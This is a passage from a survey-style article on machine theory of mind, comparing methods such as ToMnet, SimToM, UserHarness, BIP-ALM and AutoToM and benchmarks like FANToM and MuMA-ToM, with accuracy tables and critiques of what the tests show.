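A drop from 1.12 to 0.73 means that the typical probability ToMnet assigned to the agent's actual action rose from about 0.33 to 0.48. The character net accounted for nearly all of ToMnet's ability to predict which object an agent would consume. The mental state net helped more with predicting the agent's next step, which depends on what the agent has just seen.

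When the researchers limited how much information the character vector could carry, its dimensions separated the agents by species and by preferred object. ToMnet also split the agents without memory into two groups the researchers had not known about, one that explored by following walls on the right and one that followed walls on the left.

### Sally and Anne on a grid

The objects never moved in these experiments. To give agents false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues then changed the maze so that, when the agent reached the subgoal, the other four objects swapped places at random with probability 0.1. An agent with a 5 by 5 window sees two squares in each direction and misses any swap farther away.

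"Machine Theory of Mind" tested ToMnet on a version of the false-belief task. An agent was steered past its preferred blue object to a subgoal, and the objects' positions were sometimes swapped. A swap within two squares of the agent made it much less likely to turn back. A swap farther away had no effect, so the agent headed towards a place where the object might no longer be. ToMnet received the whole grid, including the swap, so to predict this behaviour it had to discount information that the agent lacked. Its predictions showed the same pattern for agents it had never encountered.

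The pattern was less sharp in a wider test on ordinary mazes. Swaps outside the window did not affect the agents' next step, but ToMnet learned a soft boundary and predicted that distant swaps might have some effect. A helper with this fault would sometimes assume that a person had noticed a change she could not have seen, and so might not mention it. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents would change course once they came across the moved objects. After training on agents with windows of different sizes, it could also infer from past behaviour how far a particular agent could see.

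Rabinowitz and colleagues removed every swap from ToMnet's training data and found, to their surprise, that its predictions in the test showed the same pattern as before. ToMnet therefore did not need examples of agents being deceived by a swap. It may have learned from watching agents explore normally that objects an agent can't see have little influence on what it does next.

That explanation also makes the result less impressive. The tests measured how much a swap changed ToMnet's prediction, and a network would pass them if it gave little weight to distant objects, even without recording where the agent thought the object was. Such a rule would have to be fairly elaborate, since it must adjust to each agent's range of vision and allow distant objects to matter later, but it would still be based on distance.

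### Stating beliefs, and using them

In the last experiment, ToMnet had to predict the agents' beliefs explicitly. The researchers trained the agents to report, at every step, the probability that each object was in each of the 121 squares or absent. ToMnet then learned to predict these reports from the agents' movements alone. It predicted that an agent would update its belief after a visible swap and keep the old belief after a hidden one, though its predictions again changed gradually between the two cases. It easily distinguished blind agents from those with a 3 by 3 window, but could hardly distinguish a 7 by 7 window from a 9 by 9 one, because the two lead to much the same behaviour.

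Rabinowitz and colleagues doubted that this method would scale, because it needs access to other agents' beliefs during training, which people rarely supply, and because a network could not predict someone's belief about every aspect of the world. They also acknowledged that ToMnet observed everything, whereas a real observer must often work out what someone else knows that it does not. ToMnet watched other agents but did not act or help them, and the researchers described building it into an agent as a later step. Cuzzolin makes acting part of the design from the start, arguing that theory of mind exists to improve an observer's dealings with other agents, and that the observer's goals determine what it watches and does.

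Whether ToMnet represents beliefs depends partly on what counts as representing them. Rabinowitz and colleagues say that it has an "implicit understanding" that agents act on their own picture of the world. They point out that psychologists credit a similar understanding to infants and apes that look where a mistaken agent will search. On this view, a model of another mind is good if it supports prediction and planning, even if it doesn't copy how that mind works.

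*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025) includes a critique by Krasnytskyi and Cuzzolin, who built an open-source version of ToMnet called ToMnet-N and repeated the false-belief test. Their network also passed, but they attribute its success largely to pattern recognition and targeted training. The original result without swaps is evidence that targeted training doesn't fully explain ToMnet's success, but it isn't evidence against pattern recognition.

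A stricter test would change the supposed belief inside the model and check whether the predicted action changes to match. Researchers cannot run this test on ToMnet, even on the version that also predicts beliefs, because its predicted belief and predicted action are separate outputs of the same network, so editing one has no effect on the other.

### What later networks changed

Several successors kept ToMnet's general plan and replaced a component. According to Mao and colleagues, *Trait-ToM* stores an agent's character in fast weights, temporary connection strengths inside the network, instead of a vector. ToMnet+ infers an agent's social network from its past trajectories and uses it to predict whom the agent will approach, with over 80% accuracy. A single character vector quickly loses information from the distant past, so *Memory-Augmented Theory of Mind Network* (2023) adds a memory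 that the network can search. The paper also adds distractors to make the false-belief test harder.

Other researchers have connected the observer to an agent that acts. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) studies cooperation with unfamiliar partners, for instance in the cooking game Overcooked. Its network learns from labels supplied by the game to estimate which intentions from a fixed list a partner has, such as picking up an onion. The network infers what the partner is about to do but does not model the partner's beliefs.

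In *HiVAE*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) compared their model directly with ToMnet, moving from small grids to a map of a real campus with 3,185 locations. They simulated 100 walkers, each with its own favourite destinations, and had the models predict where a walk would end. They scored each prediction by adding up the squared errors in its probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. After a quarter of the walk, HiVAE scored 0.10, ToMnet 0.86 and a Bayesian model 0.96. Near the end, HiVAE still scored 0.10, while ToMnet scored 0.72 and the Bayesian model 0.42.

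HiVAE's lead is very large, but its score stays flat over the course of a walk, which is odd because a destination should become easier to guess as the walker approaches it. The training and test walks came from the same walkers, who all took shortest paths, so familiar routes may explain part of the result. HiVAE has three layers named after beliefs, desires and intentions, but Doering and colleagues concede that nothing ties the layers to those mental states. The simulation also varied the walkers' desires but not their beliefs.

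### Giving belief its own channel

The same group took up that problem in a second paper, *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026). It simulates walkers who choose among 24 places, with four each for classes, food, study, socialising, exercise and rest. Every place is open, but a walker may wrongly believe that some are closed. On each trip, the walker picks an activity, then a place for it that she believes is open, and takes a fairly short route there.

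Their network, BDIBottleneck, infers the destination as follows:

1. One encoder reads ten of the walker's past trips and estimates how much she favours each place.
2. A second encoder reads five recent trips. By combining them with the older ones, the network estimates the probability that she believes each place is open. If she used to visit a café often and has stopped, she may think it has closed.
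3. A third encoder reads the current trip so far.
4. The last part predicts her destination from the 24 preferences, the 24 beliefs and the current trip. It has no other access to her past.

The restriction in the fourth step is the bottleneck, which lets a researcher change one belief and observe how the predicted destination changes. During training, the simulator supplies the walkers' true preferences and beliefs. Inferring a belief from a walker abandoning a café also relies on the simulator's rule that preferences never change, whereas a real person may have grown tired of the café.

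Doering and colleagues did not run ToMnet in this test, so the closest substitute is a network that reads the same three sets of trips but receives no labels for beliefs or desires. They also tested a network that learns from the labels but has no bottleneck, and a Bayesian inverse planner that closely matches how the simulator chooses routes. The table shows how often each model's first guess was right for 15 walkers who were not in the training data. In the last two columns, the combinations of false beliefs were also new.

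| Model | Half the trip | 90% of the trip | New beliefs, half | New beliefs, 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trip only | 26.5% | 50.6% | 27.5% | 41.0% |
| All trips, no labels (closest to ToMnet) | 28.8% | 45.2% | 28.3% | 37.6% |
| All trips, labels, no bottleneck | 27.5% | 46.0% | 28.8% | 40.9% |
| BDIBottleneck | 36.1% | 60.4% | 38.0% | 52.3% |
| Bayesian inverse planner | 40.4% | 71.3% | 39.8% | 58.3% |

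BDIBottleneck beat the other networks here, but its lead is less certain than the table suggests. On the first set of new walkers, its advantage over the network without labels was statistically significant only from 70% of the trip onwards. When Doering and colleagues repeated the training with five random starting points, the network with labels and no bottleneck averaged 25% on familiar walkers, while BDIBottleneck averaged 20%. They conclude that the bottleneck is distinctively useful because researchers can edit its beliefs and desires, not because it predicts better.

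Editing the desire channel changes the predictions much more than editing the belief channel. Halfway through a trip, replacing a walker's preferences with a pure preference for another activity raised the probability of destinations for that activity by 34 percentage points on average for familiar walkers, and by nearly as much for new ones. Marking the true destination as closed in the belief channel lowered its probability by only 1.5 percentage points for familiar walkers and 2.4 for new ones. The probability should have fallen to zero, because walkers in the simulator never go to a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief channel changed the accuracy of the predicted destinations by less than one percentage point.

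BDIBottleneck estimates beliefs poorly. It got 76% of individual beliefs right, but walkers believed about 86% of places to be open, so always predicting "open" would have scored higher. Doering and colleagues therefore prefer the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted false beliefs that walkers actually held with the share of walkers' false beliefs that the network detected. BDIBottleneck scored 0.39 on familiar walkers, compared with 0.24 for a model that predicts every place is closed. Training and testing with more false beliefs raised its score to 0.52, but also raised the score for always predicting "closed" to 0.46.

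These results depended on using the true beliefs as training labels, which MindZero doesn't need. For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest looking for indirect evidence of what they believe, such as a commuter changing her route only after the operator announces a disruption.

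## How are language models used to infer what someone believes and wants?

ToMnet and BDIBottleneck learned about agents from the behavior of simulated ones. A language model is a network trained to predict text, including many descriptions of what people want, think and do, so a researcher can give it a story and ask what a character believes. But the story usually includes facts the character doesn't know. When an object had been moved without the character's knowledge, early models often answered with its real location, as three-year-olds do in the Sally-Anne test.

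### Removing what the person did not see

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, proposed a simple remedy called SimToM. It follows the simulation theory of how people understand each other, and it uses two separate prompts, or instructions to the model. One of their examples takes place in a café:

1. A woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk.
2. While she isn't looking, a man replaces the whole milk with oat milk.
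3. The woman adds cinnamon, which the man does not see.
4. Both of them see the customer receive the drink.

To work out which latte the woman believes the customer got, SimToM first prompts the model to list the events she knows about, which should be the first, third and fourth. The second prompt contains only those events and the question. It leaves out the swap, so the only answer it supports is whole milk with cinnamon. For the man, the same procedure removes the cinnamon and leaves a plain oat-milk latte. Models given the whole story and told to reason step by step often answered oat milk with cinnamon, which is what the customer actually drank.

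Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now outdated, on false-belief questions from two benchmarks. ToMi builds Sally-and-Anne stories from templates, while BigToM uses more varied stories generated with GPT-4. SimToM raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 81% on ToMi and from 41% to 71% on BigToM. GPT-4 went from 26% to 88% on ToMi, but it already scored 89% on BigToM without SimToM. When four people wrote the lists of known events, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both benchmarks. This suggests that it could usually answer the question once someone had removed the right events, but was worse at choosing which ones to remove. Combining both steps in a single prompt lowered its scores to 59% on ToMi and 51% on BigToM.

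Removing events is enough only if the story contains everything the character knows. Wilf and colleagues also tested the model on 30 questions about everyday situations, where it had to fill in what somebody might know or feel. It correctly guessed once that a person who had not returned a message was busy with schoolwork, but it often made things up. A helper in a kitchen may also be missing some of what the person knows, because the person may remember putting the cup away yesterday, when the helper wasn't there.

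Researchers still use the two steps. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) adapts them by keeping the original story in the second prompt and telling the model to use only its notes on what the character could observe and infer. This is a weaker safeguard than deleting the events the character didn't see, because the model can still draw on them.

SymbolicToM, from *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), instead records each character's beliefs in explicit symbols outside the language model. Zhang, Jin and colleagues tested it in *AutoToM* (2025), and it scored 98.6% on ToMi. They could not run it on BigToM's freer stories because it builds its record from ToMi's fixed sentence patterns.

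### Following the person through the story

Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, extend the record to what the person wants and does. At each step t, their system applies this loop:

environment Eₜ → observation Oₜ → belief Bₜ → action Aₜ → environment Eₜ₊₁

The action depends on the person's goal as well as her belief. For the woman in the café, the first part of the loop looks like this:

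| Event | What she observes | What she believes is in the cup |
|---|---|---|
| She pours whole milk | The milk going in | Whole milk |
| The man swaps in oat milk | Nothing | Whole milk |
| She adds cinnamon | The cinnamon going in | Whole milk and cinnamon |
| The customer takes the drink | The handover | Whole milk and cinnamon |

If the customer asks her whether the drink contains dairy, UserHarness should predict that she will say yes, because she wants to answer honestly and believes the cup holds whole milk. It can also keep a separate entry for what the man thinks she believes.

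Fixed rules update these entries. A person's beliefs change when she observes an event or hears a message. If she misses an event, she keeps her old belief. The language model translates the story into a form the rules can use and checks the result, and it answers by itself only when the rules don't produce an answer. In a multiple-choice test, UserHarness rejects any option that would require the person to know something she didn't observe or to act against her belief and goal.

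Qian and colleagues tested it on five benchmarks, using only text. Two were ToMi and BigToM. In the third, MMToM-QA, someone searches an apartment for an object. In the fourth, MuMA-ToM, people help or hinder each other. The fifth, Hi-ToM, has nested beliefs up to the fourth order. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | ToMi | BigToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Average |
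|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked directly | 79.7 | 86.9 | 48.7 | 75.7 | 72.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.4, told to track beliefs in its own text | 85.7 | 98.3 | 62.8 | 64.8 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| GPT-5.4 with UserHarness | 100 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 95.9 | 86.8 | 95.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with UserHarness | 100 | 82.8 | 96.7 | 95.6 | 86.4 | 92.3 |
| UserHarness rules, no language model | 100 | 6.8 | 91.3 | 93.7 | 86.4 | 75.6 |

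The version with Claude Opus had the best average, 95.9%. The version with Llama 3.1 8B came within four points of that, although this small model averaged only 51% when asked directly.

The bottom row makes these scores weaker evidence about language models. On four of the five benchmarks, the rules did nearly as well without a language model. Qian and colleagues had adapted the rules to each benchmark and refined them by looking at the test questions, though not at the answers. On the fifth benchmark, BigToM, the rules alone scored only 6.8%, whereas guessing between two options would score about 50%. The rules evidently fell back on a default answer that was nearly always wrong. With random guesses on BigToM instead, the rules alone would have averaged about 84% across the five benchmarks.

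The rules' score of 91.3% on MMToM-QA from the text alone also looks too high. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that people who had only the text scored 82.5%, because some questions depend on what the video shows. The rules therefore probably rely on regularities in how the questions were generated. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that such rules can exploit some benchmarks, which may therefore overestimate a model's theory of mind.

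They also let the language models override the rules' answers, and average accuracy fell for every model they tried. The models rejected many correct answers and accepted many wrong ones. This is a reason to limit how much a model can override the rules on these benchmarks, but the rules had been fitted to the benchmarks. On an unfamiliar kind of story, the rules would make more mistakes, and letting a model override them might be more useful.

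### Using a language model in place of the planner

Jin and colleagues sped up inverse planning with a method called BIP-ALM, which uses a language model instead of a planner to estimate how likely an action would be under each belief and goal.

They developed it for MMToM-QA, which has 600 questions about 134 videos of a simulated person looking for things in an apartment. Each question has two options. BIP-ALM answers as follows:

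1. A vision program turns each video frame into a description of which objects are where. GPT-4 turns the accompanying text into symbols such as In(apple, fridge), and actions into short commands such as "walk towards kitchen".
2. The method merges the two sources into one sequence of states and actions.
3. GPT-4 turns the two answer options into two hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a belief about where the goal object is.
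4. BIP-ALM estimates what the person believed at each earlier step. It starts with every location equally likely and updates the belief with whatever the person could see.
5. A small language model, trained further on 1,000 simulated videos, receives the state, the goal and the belief, and gives the probability of the action that the person took.

The method then computes the odds of the first hypothesis against the second:

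odds = [π(aₜ | g₁, b₁) / π(aₜ | g₂, b₂)] × [P(b₁ | past) / P(b₂ | past)] × Π [π(a | g₁, b̂) / π(a | g₂, b̂)]

Here π is the language model's probability for an action, g and b are the supposed goal and current belief, and b̂ is the estimated belief at an earlier step. The product Π runs over all earlier actions. The middle factor compares how plausible the two beliefs are given what the person has seen.

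In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass on the kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another. A language model can help infer whether she wants the wine glass or a cupcake. Suppose it assigns her walk to the first cabinet a probability of 0.3 if she wants a cupcake she hasn't found yet, and 0.03 if she wants the glass she has just seen. If both goals were equally likely before, the odds are now ten to one for the cupcake, a probability of 0.91. Each further action updates the odds in the same way.

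With text and video together, BIP-ALM got 76.7% right, compared with 93.0% for people and 44.0% for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V did much worse when the person's belief was false. For example, somebody looking for wine who is about to open a fridge presumably thinks there is wine in it. GPT-4V chose that answer 94% of the time when the object was in the container, but only 13% when it was not. BIP-ALM chose it 88% and 68% of the time, respectively. When the person had just opened a container and closed it without taking anything, GPT-4V inferred the right goal in only 4% of cases, compared with 72% for BIP-ALM. Jin and colleagues suspect that GPT-4V kept choosing an object inside the container.

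Its language models had only six or seven billion parameters, so the advantage came from the structure around them. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) later used a small trained model to guide much larger ones of up to 405 billion parameters and found that accuracy rose with size.

BIP-ALM works only in the world its designers described, where every goal is to find an object and every belief is about where that object is. Its accuracy drops to 33.9% on MuMA-ToM, where people talk to each other and may help or hinder one another. *MuMA-ToM* (2024) introduced a successor, LIMP, which adds social goals and beliefs about other people's goals. LIMP scored 76.6%, but its designers also chose the mental variables in advance.

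### Choosing which mental states to infer

AutoToM makes that choice for each question. A language model first extracts the events and proposes the smallest set of mental variables that might answer the question, using only the latest step of the story. It then suggests a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that connect them, such as how likely an action is under a given belief and goal. From these, AutoToM computes the posterior and gives the set of variables a score:

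U = −H − 0.02 × n

H is the entropy of the answer, which measures uncertainty. It is 0 when one answer is certain and 0.693 when two answers are equally likely. n is the number of mental variables, so AutoToM adds a variable only if it makes the answer sufficiently more certain. If no variable helps enough, AutoToM goes one step further back in the story. It stops when U reaches −0.693.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Kavya, a florist who sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she then starts arranging them in a bouquet. AutoToM first models only her observations and beliefs, which gives a probability of 0.50 that she thinks the roses are fresh. U is then −0.733, slightly too low, so AutoToM adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with that goal would be unlikely to use roses she knew were damaged, so the probability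 rises to 0.97 and U to −0.195.

The stopping rule is lenient. With three mental variables and two possible answers, AutoToM stops once one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. A more serious weakness is that U increases with certainty even when the answer is wrong. For example, the person who walks to a drawer of spoons does so because she thinks the cup is there. If AutoToM's first proposal left out beliefs, it could become confident that she wants a spoon and stop before considering that she might have a false belief. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that AutoToM sometimes fails to recognise that a variable is relevant.

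The first version of AutoToM, with GPT-4o as its language model, averaged 80.9% on the same five benchmarks, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone. AutoToM scored 82.7% when the researchers chose the variables, so choosing them automatically lowered accuracy by only 1.8 percentage points. A later version reached 82.4%. AutoToM can also do worse than the language model alone. On ToMi's questions about where an object really is, it got 7% wrong, while GPT-4o made no mistakes.

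The first version used about 30 language model calls and 11,300 tokens (the word fragments that such models process) to answer an average question. It would have been much slower on long stories if it could not select which time steps to use. On MMToM-QA, using every time step raised the number of calls from 31 to 117 and improved accuracy by only one percentage point.

### Keeping several explanations in words

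AutoToM analyses a finished story, but a helper has to revise its view of a person as they act. ThoughtTracing, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps several weighted hypotheses about a person's mind, written as ordinary sentences. It resembles the SIPS algorithm from the section on inverse planning, except that SIPS's hypotheses are goals and partial plans.

Suppose the helper gives equal weight to "she wants the cup and thinks it is in the drawer" and "she wants a spoon". The person opens the drawer, pushes the spoons aside and keeps looking. If the language model assigns this behaviour a probability of 0.8 under the first sentence and 0.1 under the second, the weights become 0.89 and 0.11. No one has to define symbols for cups or drawers. But the weights are only as accurate as the language model's probabilities, and if those are repeatedly wrong for the same kind of action,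 the errors multiply.

The amount of computation grows with the number of hypotheses and the number of actions, since each new action has to be judged under every hypothesis. In their MindZero paper, Zhang and colleagues list this approach, along with BIP-ALM, LIMP and AutoToM, among those that require too much computation for live assistance.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A language model might also represent someone's belief without stating it. To test this, researchers record the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, as it processes many stories in which they know whether a character is mistaken. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the character is mistaken. If the probe predicts this correctly for new stories, the activations contain information about the character's belief.

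Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used probes to read beliefs from language models' activations. When they changed the activations along the directions they had found with the probes, the models' performance on theory-of-mind questions changed considerably.

The second experiment matters because a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe reads. In many false-belief stories, for example, the character is mistaken exactly when she has left the room, so a probe could succeed by detecting that somebody left, even if the model never inferred what she believes. A model may also contain a real estimate of her belief that does not affect its answer, just as ToMnet's predicted beliefs did not affect its predicted actions.

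Changing a model's activations is a better test, but a large enough change can disrupt the model in many ways. If the change affected only the model's representation of a character's belief, the model should give a different answer about where she will look for an object and the same answer about where the object is. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. Researchers could also use stories in which a character leaves but learns from a friend that the object was moved, so that a character who leaves is not always mistaken.

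A probe would be very fast for a helper to use, since it adds almost no computation to running the model. But it can detect only the kinds of belief it was trained on, and it requires access to the model's internal activations, which companies that sell a model as an online service do not usually provide.

### What a helper would have to pay for each method

The methods differ most in how they divide the work between the language model and the designer. The averages below are for the five benchmarks.

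| Method | Accuracy | Computation per question | What a human can inspect | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimToM with GPT-4o | 65% average | Two prompts | The list of known events | The prompts |
| UserHarness | 92–96% average | About 156–187 output tokens | Each belief and the event behind it | Update rules, adapted to each benchmark |
| BIP-ALM | 77% on MMToM-QA | One estimate per action and hypothesis, plus parsing | Symbols and odds | Symbols, types of goal, training videos |
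| AutoToM with GPT-4o, first version | 81% average | About 30 calls and 11,300 tokens | Variables, hypotheses and probabilities | The types of variable allowed |

UserHarness looks the fastest and most accurate, but it leaves much of the work to the person who writes the rules. Its token count is also approximate and excludes the computation done by the rules. AutoToM uses more computation per question because it builds a new model each time, but it better indicates how a system can handle a story its designers did not foresee.

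UserHarness and AutoToM also make errors easier to trace than a language model's prose explanation does. AutoToM computes its answer from the hypotheses and probabilities it displays, so a researcher can change one and see whether the answer changes. A language model's prose explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

All these accuracy figures come from tests that supply information a helper would have to work out. BIP-ALM and LIMP take their hypotheses from the answer options, and *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that researchers had tested them only on multiple-choice questions. A helper must think of the possible goals and beliefs itself. Most of the stories also state who was in the room when an object moved, whereas a helper in a real kitchen would have to see that. With only the video, BIP-ALM's accuracy on MMToM-QA fell from 76.7% to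 61.2%, and human accuracy fell from 93.0% to 68.9%.

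## What do question-and-answer tests of theory of mind show?

The accuracy figures in the previous section come from tests in which a model reads a story or watches a video, then answers questions about what someone in it believes, wants or will do. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers on machine theory of mind and finds that most research so far used false-belief tests. Other tests cover more kinds of reasoning, and some make it harder for a model to answer correctly for the wrong reason.

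### Stories built from templates

ToMi's Sally-and-Anne stories, each about five very short sentences long, test only whether a model can distinguish where a character last saw an object from where the object is now. BigToM links what a character perceives, believes and does, and asks models to infer one from another. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, report that GPT-4's answers on BigToM followed human patterns of inference. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports the same for many of the tasks but describes GPT-4's performance as far from consistent.

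Hi-ToM isolates nesting, and the language models of 2023 did worse with each added layer.

Templates let designers produce thousands of questions with little effort and change one event at a time. But a program can exploit the template, as Qian and colleagues' rules did on ToMi, so a perfect score on that test is weak evidence of a more general ability. Without such rules, GPT-5.4 got about a fifth of the ToMi questions wrong.

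### The dispute over false-belief tasks

Kosinski started the best-known argument about these tests by claiming that language models could pass them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks by hand, to avoid stories the models might have memorised. Some followed the Sally-and-Anne pattern. In others, a character finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and the model must say what she thinks is inside. According to Hu and colleagues, Kosinski tested eleven models, and the best, GPT-4, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) cites 93% for the older GPT-3.5, the level of a nine-year-old. The two figures come from different versions of Kosinski's work and are not comparable.

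Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in the models by itself, or the classic tasks do not measure it.

Ullman replied in 2023 by making small changes to the stories. In one, the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn and the label no longer misleads her. GPT-3.5 had passed the original version, but its answers often failed to reflect how such changes altered what the character believed. A model that has learned to answer such stories with whatever is written on the label would make this mistake.

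Strachan and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human participants on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, misdirection and indirect requests, such as saying "it's cold in here" to get someone to close the window.

All these scores are out of date, since the models date from 2023 or before. The disagreement about how to read them is still relevant, and Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, argue that the two sides were asking different questions. One is whether a model infers the same mental state from an action as people do, and the other is whether it uses the same process to infer it. A calculator that looks up products in a stored table gives the same answers as someone who multiplies, without doing any multiplication. Most of the evidence that language models have theory of mind concerns their answers, and most of the evidence against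 it comes from altered stories designed to reveal how they reach those answers, so both sides can be right.

A helper can reason differently from people, but it must be right about situations that no test covers, so Ullman's transparent bag is a fair challenge for a helper too. But it tests more than the understanding of belief, because the model must also work out that people can see through transparent plastic. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that altered stories can turn a test of theory of mind into a test of general reasoning.

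### A conversation that someone leaves

In *FANToM*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2023) tried to catch lucky answers by asking about the same fact in several ways. FANToM has about 10,000 questions on 256 conversations in which people come and go. In one conversation, Kailey goes to get coffee. While she is away, Linda tells David and Sally that her dog is a golden retriever. Kailey comes back, and the conversation moves on.

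The right answer to "What breed does Kailey think the dog is?" is that she does not know. A shortcut, picking the words in the conversation that best match the question, would give "golden retriever". The designers made this error more likely by making the wrong answers share more words with the conversation than the right ones do.

Each fact comes with six types of question:

- What does Kailey believe about the breed, in the model's own words?
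- Which of two statements about her belief is right?
- Who could say what breed the dog is? The model must list everyone who could and nobody else.
- Could David say? Could Kailey? The model answers yes or no for each person.
- Given that the dog is a golden retriever, who knows this? Again the model lists the names.
- Does Sally know it? Does Kailey?

The correct answers depend on who was present when Linda spoke. Under the strict measure, called "All", a model gets credit for an item only if it correctly answers every type of question about the fact except the first, which is hard to mark. A second version of the measure includes the first type too.

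The table gives results from 2023 for short excerpts, as percentages. Guessing would score 50% on the two-option question.

| | Belief, two options | List who could answer | List who knows | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8 | 90.6 | 90.6 | 87.5 |
| GPT-4 | 73.3 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4, told to reason step by step | 80.6 | 51.1 | 63.6 | 26.6 |
| Flan-T5 XL, trained on FANToM | 93.4 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 53.7 |

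GPT-4 was much better at choosing Kailey's belief than at listing who knew the breed, even though choosing correctly depends on knowing who knew it. Kim and colleagues call this *illusory* theory of mind. The small model in the last row shows why they needed the strict measure. After training on other FANToM conversations, it matched people on the two-option question but answered every question correctly for barely half of the facts. It may have learned which kind of option tends to be correct, which would not help it list names.

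The human baseline is small. Eleven students answered 32 sets of questions, one student per set, and got 28 completely right, which is consistent with a true rate between about 72% and 95%. They also had an easier task, because Kim and colleagues considered the yes-or-no questions redundant for people and left them out. Still, the students' eight wrong answers all fell within four sets, as one would expect if each student formed a single picture of the conversation and answered every question from it.

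FANToM mostly tests whether a model recognises ignorance. Kailey usually has no belief about the breed, whereas Sally is sure that her marble is in the basket. A helper must handle both cases, but unlike a person who knows that she doesn't know something, a person with a false belief has no reason to ask.

Adding a layer of nested belief made questions harder in Hi-ToM but not in FANToM. In FANToM, models did slightly better on questions about what David thinks Kailey believes than on questions about what Kailey believes. Both answers depend on the fact that Kailey was absent, so the second layer probably gives the model little more to work out.

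### The same test in 2026

In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60% on the "All" measure in an independent re-run of FANToM. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, far above any model in the table but 20 points below people. The models also remained clearly behind people on the two kinds of question about who knows what, and did better when choosing between two stated beliefs.

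The improvement since 2023 is real, but its size is uncertain. The re-run used a sample of 174 of the 870 question sets, and a small language model marked the answers instead of the original word-matching rules, which may have rejected some correct answers in 2023. Current models commonly reason before they answer, so GPT-4's score of 26.6% with step-by-step reasoning may be a fairer starting point than its 12.3% without it.

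The strict measure makes moderate error rates look large. A model that got each of the five types of question right 92% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would score only about 66% on "All". That strictness is fair, because a helper that accounts for what Kailey missed at one moment but not the next will treat her inconsistently.

The remaining mistakes included both overestimating and underestimating what people knew. In one conversation, Josue described how volunteering in a village in Ecuador had changed his priorities, and Nathaniel arrived afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 credited Nathaniel with knowing about it, as if he had heard what was said before he joined. In another conversation, GPT-5.5 left a man off the list of those who knew something about a woman's experiences, although he had been present, because he had not explicitly confirmed that he knew. The first mistake would lead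 a helper to leave someone without information they need, and the second to repeat what they have already heard.

The 2023 results had a similar pattern. Models mostly listed too many people. When Kim and colleagues told them to reason step by step, the models listed fewer people who were unaware but, in most cases, left out more who were aware. Some of the improvement from reasoning may therefore come from models being more cautious about attributing knowledge to people.

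### Two people with goals of their own

The tests so far are in text and are about beliefs. *MuMA-ToM* has 225 interactions between two simulated people in a household. Each is told partly in text and partly in video, so a model must combine the two, whereas in MMToM-QA either the text or the video covers the whole activity. MuMA-ToM's 900 questions are divided equally among a person's belief about the world, her social goal (to help, to hinder or neither) and her belief about the other person's goal.

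In one item, John asks Mary where the beer is. She says she saw it on the coffee table, and he finds it there. The model must then say where Mary was least likely to think the beer was, assuming she was trying to hinder John. The answer is the coffee table, because she meant to send him to the wrong place and was mistaken about where the beer was. A model that assumes people believe what they say would get this wrong, since it would infer that Mary thought the beer was on the coffee table.

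The condition about Mary's motive is necessary because her behaviour alone has two possible explanations. She may have had a true belief and meant to help John, or had a false belief and helped him by accident while trying to hinder him. The designers therefore supply assumptions about two of the three mental states and ask for the third. This gives every question a clear answer, but it removes much of the difficulty a real helper would face, since nobody would tell it what Mary intended.

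LIMP, the method introduced with the test, treats each person as a planner who also models the other. At level 0, person i considers only the physical state s. At level 1, her picture of the situation is

isᵢ,₁ = (s, bⱼ,₀, gⱼ)

where bⱼ,₀ is what the other person, j, believes about the physical state, and gⱼ is j's goal. Person i chooses actions and words according to this picture and her own goal. LIMP works backwards from what she does and says much as BIP-ALM does, but each hypothesis covers all three mental states, and the method needs no hand-made symbols or specially trained language model.

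Suppose the language model gives Mary's remark a probability of 0.05 if she wants to hinder John and knows the beer is on the coffee table, and 0.5 if she wants to hinder him and thinks it is in the fridge. If the two hypotheses were equally likely before the remark, the second is ten times as likely as the first after it.

People answered nearly all the questions correctly, compared with 76.6% for LIMP. Each question has three options, so BIP-ALM's 33.9% was no better than guessing. When Qian and colleagues later asked GPT-5.4 the questions directly, using only text, it scored within a percentage point of LIMP. This suggests that newer models can achieve on their own much of the improvement that LIMP's structure once provided.

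### A battery of abilities

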